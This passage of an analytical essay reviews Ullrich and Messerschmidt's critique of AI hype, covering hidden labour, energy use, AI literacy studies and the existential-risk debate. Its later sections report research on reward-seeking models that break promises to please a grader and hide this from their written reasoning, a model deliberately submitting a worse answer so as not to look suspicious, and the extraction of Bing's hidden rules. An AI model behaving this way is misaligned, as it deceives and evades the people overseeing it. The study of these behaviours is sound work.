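In their view, the answers also omitted the people who make chatbots work. The paper mentions click workers who filter disturbing material, and its reference list includes Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). Perrigo found that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Humanlike language helps to hide this work, because people who say that the chatbot "knows"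 what is offensive are less likely to ask who taught it.

Sometimes the hidden people do the work the machine is supposed to do, as in Kempelen's chess automaton. In *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), US prosecutors allege that the founder of Nate, a shopping app, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed most of them by hand.

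Ullrich and Messerschmidt also write that ChatGPT would not give correct information about the energy needed for training and operation, or about the whole life of a data centre. Such omissions can leave out a large share of emissions. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat (2022) calculated that the electricity directly used to train BLOOM, a large language model, caused 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The total rose to 50.5 tonnes when they included manufacturing the equipment and running it idle.

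Companies have since published more about the energy their models use in operation. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Cooper Elsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a median text prompt to Google's Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, someone who sends twenty prompts a day uses under two kilowatt-hours a year, which is very little for a household. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that this will more than double by 2030. The data-centre total includes much besides AI, and the per-prompt figure leaves out training. A chatbot with web search can now find both figures, but a user who sees only one may draw the wrong conclusion.

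### Who gains from the mystery

In his project description at the Weizenbaum Institute, Ullrich compares AI to a Rorschach test, a comparison that also suits politics. In the 2024 paper, he and Messerschmidt write that the promise of AI, more than AI itself, has influenced politics through the billions that investors have spent, demanded or expected. They consider these expectations so similar to earlier promises about digitalisation that one could swap "AI" and "digitalisation" in political speeches without losing any meaning.

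Their own evidence complicates the idea of a collective delusion. They cite a German survey by Initiative D21, in which only about one in three people with little formal education believed that digitalisation benefits them, compared with nearly twice that share of highly educated people. If enthusiasm came simply from a lack of knowledge, one might expect the reverse, although the survey asked about digital technology in general, not AI.

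The claim about companies has better support. Ullrich and Messerschmidt say that funding encourages developers to label ordinary statistics as AI. For *The State of AI* (2019), the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence of AI that mattered to the product. It also reported that start-ups with the label attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other technology firms. An outside database had often applied the label, but the companies had little reason to object.

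Actual uses of AI often go unmentioned. Ullrich and Messerschmidt give the examples of smartphone cameras that turn several blurred shots into one sharp picture, and a German recipe magazine whose publisher had used ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney without telling readers. Rehak's own circle has handled this better. FIfF-Kommunikation's *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025), which includes a new article by Rehak on misleading stories about AI, has a cover made with ChatGPT and prints the prompt inside.

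A dispute from autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate a result from its marketing. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In October, CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the *New York Times* in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

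The dispute is mainly about credit. "Claude-led" presents the program as the discoverer, and "agents" is one of the words Rehak would abolish. If Mestre is right, the phrase hides the people who steered the search, much as "AI" hid the shoppers at Nate. But the Rorschach comparison doesn't fit this case, because an inkblot contains nothing to find, while the search produced a particular enzyme system whose function biologists can investigate, whoever deserves the credit.

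More ordinary uses of AI don't depend on such a story. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about a sixth of a forty-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, so some of the saved time creates work at the next stage. Gains of this size make it hard to maintain Ullrich and Messerschmidt's 2024 claim that the promise of AI, not the technology itself, has the influence.

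They offer less evidence against politicians, and do not show that any politician has kept the public uninformed to win votes. Their accusation against scientists is more specific. They say that researchers who depend on AI funding have a motive to join in the hype, and that this makes it hard for independent critics to be heard.

### Learning by making

Ullrich's remedy is critical AI literacy. Besides skill with prompts, he and Messerschmidt include understanding how a system works, what it does to society, and when it is worth using. They borrow these three perspectives from the German Informatics Society's 2016 declaration on digital education. Critical AI literacy also requires citizens to know who built a system and who bears the costs.

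The Mitsuku chapter mentions a good teaching example, a learning machine that Donald Michie built in the 1960s from 304 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a win, the operator adds to each box used three beads of the colour drawn from it. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn. If a box holds two red and two blue beads and red leads to a win, the chance of drawing red next time rises from 50% to about 71%. Anyone who has played a few rounds knows exactly what "learning" means here, but nobody can follow a language model's billions of parameters in this way.

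Ullrich has tried several formats for this kind of teaching. In 2018, the Turing Bus held one-day events at schools, with afternoon sessions for the public, according to the launch announcement (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2018). The following year it visited schools, youth clubs and hackspaces in rural areas (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2019). In a later project at the Weizenbaum Institute, he planned workshops where people would build with AI and use it on complex environmental data.

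At the re:publica conference, Ullrich's *Discourse, Data, and Dragons* (2024) offered a role-playing game in which six to twelve people try to stop species extinction and marine pollution. The players have different goals and biases, and they are given sensors, small Raspberry Pi computers, pen and paper. They may communicate only in machine-readable form, so they experience how much of an argument is lost when they turn it into data. Mini-games explain AI without a computer.

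His 2026 keynote in Berlin has the same aim. The Ecologic Institute, which organised the event, quotes his conclusion that the disenchantment of AI begins when we "stop being just users and become creators again". This asks more of people than the sociologist Max Weber, who made "disenchantment" famous, did. For Weber, it was enough that tram passengers knew they could find out how the tram worked, though most would rely on it without ever doing so.

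The KI-Ideenwerkstatt, the workshop where Ullrich works, does not always follow the advice against humanlike language. In the 2024 paper, he and Messerschmidt list complaining city trees among current ideas for giving environmental data a voice. A year later, the workshop exhibited a talking tree called Citronella, according to 48 Stunden Neukölln's *Eco AI Lab* (2025). Next to the tree was a bird-call classifier that runs on a small computer, which is much closer to what Ullrich recommends. A talking tree may do no harm if visitors can also see how it works.

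There is some evidence that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, because it seems magical to them (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025). The paper adds that companies might profit from targeting such customers and that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal. This is close to what Ullrich and Messerschmidt suspect, but wanting to use a tool is different from trusting it too much.

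The results on misplaced trust itself are discouraging. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve logic problems with the help of AI. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points out of twenty, and those with more technical knowledge of AI judged their own performance less accurately. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted about 52% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, but it did lead students to reject more of the correct suggestions.

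Ullrich's approach may work better than giving people a text to read, because participants build something. His project description includes a plan to evaluate the workshops, but it dates from before they took place and contains no results. He could adapt Puppart and Aru's test by giving participants a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers before and after a workshop. The workshop would have worked if they rejected more of the wrong answers afterwards without also rejecting more of the right ones.

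## How he relates to AI risk and AI safety

Ullrich and Messerschmidt are dismissive of existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently escapes human control. They write that their 2024 paper deals with machine learning as a tool, not with "the science-fiction" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any mental task. They praise a TED talk by Sasha Luccioni, the Hugging Face researcher behind the BLOOM estimate, and quote its closing remark that a focus on existential risk is "a distraction" from the effects AI already has. They don't argue for this view at length in the paper, but mostly express it by endorsing other people's statements, above all a reply to an open letter.

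### The pause letter and the reply

The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs, but also about "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us.

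The first work in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised the rush towards ever larger language models. They objected to its environmental impact and expense, and to the harm that programs can do by convincingly mimicking people. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the listed authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted people to concentrate on companies that exploit workers and centralise power. Ullrich and Messerschmidt quote the end of the statement and say they "completely agree".

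The reply and the paper conflate three claims: that attention to future risk draws attention away from present harm, that the warnings serve the people who issue them, and that the feared systems are imaginary. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### Does the future crowd out the present?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the claim about attention with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

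The doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in that study considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

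But Luccioni's complaint was about what people work on as well as what they worry about. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on rogue superintelligence cannot spend the same afternoon on the pay of click workers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, also makes this distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

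In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that warnings of extinction distract politicians from current problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs exist, since removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A few American examples also cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. But Ullrich and Messerschmidt offer no better evidence. They complain that the EU's AI Act is weak on sustainability and blame lobbying for this.

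A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. In *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn of HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, criticise a *Der Spiegel* cover story that compared AI to the atomic bomb. They write that the story vividly described drones and autonomous combat jets but never used the term "autonomous weapon systems", under which states have been discussing binding rules at the United Nations since 2014. Readers may have finished it frightened without knowing which negotiations to follow. A survey that only measures how worried people are would miss that kind of distraction.

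Campaigners who fear extinction from AI may struggle to keep the public engaged. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that talk of existential risk has not mobilised people for long, but that concern rises when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Musk and the moratorium

Ullrich and Messerschmidt support the claim about motives with a single example. They write that billionaires publicly call for a moratorium on AI research "only to subsequently acquire an AI company", and that this shows how dishonest the debate is. They name nobody, but their footnote leads to the pause letter, which Elon Musk signed, and their reference list includes the announcement of Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI.

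If they mean Musk, they are wrong about both what he did and when. He founded the company himself on 9 March 2023, and eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* places this in the weeks before he signed the letter. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* adds that the Nevada filing lists him as sole director. The correct order makes him look worse, because a ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer with no model could have used the six months to catch up. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the institute behind the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

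None of this shows whether the warning is true. Musk was one of thousands of signatories, and other people have given something up to issue similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Sceptics can be suspected of self-interest too. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, as saying that current problems deserve our full attention, and Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding limits on large models. Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the reply, both worked at Hugging Face, whose business depends on sharing models. Their arguments deserve an answer anyway. A financial stake is a good reason to stop companies from writing the rules, but it is weak evidence about whether a forecast is correct.

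### Longtermism

Ullrich and Messerschmidt also count the ideology of longtermism, which holds that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time, among the fictions that have "misguided AI development for decades" and still distort criticism of it. A passage from the reply, quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), similarly describes the Future of Life Institute as longtermist and associates it with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space.

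If a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. This worries critics because anyone who treats the trillion as reliable can use it to justify postponing almost any present problem. But people can reasonably fear extinction without counting future lives. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would matter even to someone who cared nothing about the distant future. It is hard to know, though, whether 1% is anywhere near right.

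The historical claim has less support. The word "longtermism" only came into use around 2017, and the paper names no decision that longtermists changed. Ideas about superhuman machines have influenced the industry. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher whom Ullrich and Messerschmidt cite, traces the outlook of AI's elites to transhumanism and longtermism in a talk covered by heise online's *Philosopher*. But he is describing people who want to build such machines, and many who warn of existential risk want to prevent that. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

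### Imaginary minds

The 2026 results in mathematics make it harder to dismiss very capable AI as science fiction, but a system can prove theorems without endangering anyone. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that AI could be dangerous. People cannot say exactly what they want from a system, just as King Midas did not foresee that his wish would turn his food to gold. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and gathers resources. If it could also improve itself, it might outwit the people trying to correct it. Sceptics, including El Louadi (2025) in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dispute the whole argument.

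Researchers can now study the first step in real models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training leads a model to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, instead of what its developers want. The two usually coincide, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is pursuing. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing a programming task.

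A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version from the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that the training made the model more responsive to the grader.

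The experiment tested unfinished models in artificial situations, and breaking a promise in a programming exercise is far from a catastrophe. It supports the first step of the argument but doesn't show whether machines could improve themselves or seize control. Højmark and colleagues measure how a model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes, without having to decide whether it "wants" anything. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

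Calling the minds imaginary also does not answer concerns about misuse. Swoboda and colleagues mention a drug-design system that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, a task that did not require general intelligence.

Ullrich and Messerschmidt give a better reply elsewhere in their paper, quoting a remark that the trouble with AI is "its ability to do things badly, and our reliance on it nevertheless". If disaster comes from gullible officials and reckless companies, society can deal with them without studying rogue machines. Swoboda and colleagues accept half of this argument. They agree that many serious risks would shrink if people were less careless, but argue that finding out which kinds of carelessness matter most may require studying the worst cases. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential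 Risk Factor*, add that present harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a public that no longer believes anything it reads would cope badly with a pandemic. The pause letter's notes also list their paper.

### Hügel and Jonas

Not everyone in Ullrich's circle dismisses the long-term danger of AI. Stefan Hügel chairs FIfF, the association of computer scientists in which Ullrich is active. In *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar*, he discusses Stephen Hawking's fear that self-improving AI could displace humanity. People may call that fear alarmist, Hügel writes, but it would probably be unwise to ignore it. He still concludes that the risks to civil rights and privacy are serious enough on their own, and he wants an early-warning system for further developments.

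Hügel's evidence is sometimes weaker than his conclusion. He describes how Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden rules. After reports about this appeared, the chatbot called von Hagen an enemy, and Hügel asks whether this is a primitive form of self-awareness. Ullrich could fairly answer that a chatbot with access to those reports can continue a story about a conflict without being aware of anything.

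Hügel bases his caution on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who demanded that people act in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. Ullrich and Messerschmidt also draw on Jonas, adopting his "heuristic of fear", the rule that people should consider a technology's dangers before its opportunities. They then point to an existing risk assessment and turn to the enthusiasm for AI. But Jonas was thinking of technologies that could threaten humanity's survival. Anyone who follows his rule has to examine whether AI is one of them before setting the possibility aside, though the rule doesn't show that it is.

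### The horse and its examiner

Ullrich and Messerschmidt agree with many safety researchers about what a test result proves. They want people to unmask "Clever Hans" systems, which give right answers for wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to solve sums and tap out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reacting to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when it reached the right number.

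Højmark and colleagues give the modern example of a program that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Their own results resemble the case of Clever Hans even more closely, because the model responded to its examiner. Much as Pfungst did with the horse, they separated the examiner's signal from the intended answer and watched which one the model followed.

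Ullrich and Messerschmidt doubt that explainable AI, a field that tries to make the results of AI systems understandable, can settle such questions. They argue that disclosing a model's calculations is no use in practice because the numbers do not show why the model treats two words as similar. Developers can add a second system to explain the first, for instance by colouring the parts of a picture that influenced the result. But Ullrich and Messerschmidt consider this "more akin to a plausible text" than an explanation, and someone would then have to explain the second system. They compare such explanations to those given in recruitment, where an employer's stated reason for a decision can differ completely from the real one.

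Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in the reasoning that models write down before they answer. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the models acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Researchers can recover some unwritten reasoning only from a model's internal activity, which requires another tool that someone has to trust.

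People can test an instrument without fully explaining it. They used thermometers long before physicists understood heat, because they could check them against melting ice and boiling water. Researchers can similarly check whether their tool detects a known goal in a model, as Højmark and colleagues did. A tool that passes may still miss a goal that nobody planted, so the test justifies only limited trust.

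### Rules, hidden prompts and open models

Ullrich's political demands overlap with those of the people he criticises. He and Messerschmidt want regulation that protects people's rights against companies. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, calls for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices in its summary of the reply to the pause letter, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter's signatories asked for new regulators, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules should respond to how companies behave now or how capable their systems become, though an inspector with access to a lab could check both.

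Ullrich and Messerschmidt also want companies to disclose all internal prompts and sources. They write that the tools of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are vulnerable to attack "precisely because" these companies hide how they work, but secrecy is not the cause. A language model receives its instructions and outside text in the same stream and can confuse them, whether or not the instructions are public. Von Hagen's success with Bing shows that secrecy offers little protection either. Users still have a good reason to want disclosure, because it would let them see whether a company has told its chatbot to favour certain opinions or products, and check the sources of an answer. Musk's company now publishes instructions for Grok.

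Ullrich and Messerschmidt place their greatest hopes in open models, which anyone can download and run. After Meta published LLaMA in 2023, a community soon got such models to work on home computers. They hope that projects like this will challenge large companies and make AI a common good. They compare free models to books in an open library, which help only those who know how to use them. Open models also help safety research. Højmark and colleagues needed OpenAI's cooperation to study o3's training, but outsiders can repeat their other tests on the open model gpt-oss-120b.

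But the library comparison leaves out misuse. A book about locks can teach a patient reader to pick one, but a capable model may pick the lock itself. Swoboda and colleagues warn that language models could give small groups step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons. Developers can leave such material out of the training data, but anyone who has the published model's parameters can try to train it back in.

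People can also use open models to find weaknesses in their own software, and a small organisation may prefer a model that no supplier can withdraw. Ullrich and Messerschmidt do not discuss whether some models are too dangerous to publish. If they applied Jonas's rule here, they would want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, because once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot switch it off as a company can with its own chatbot.
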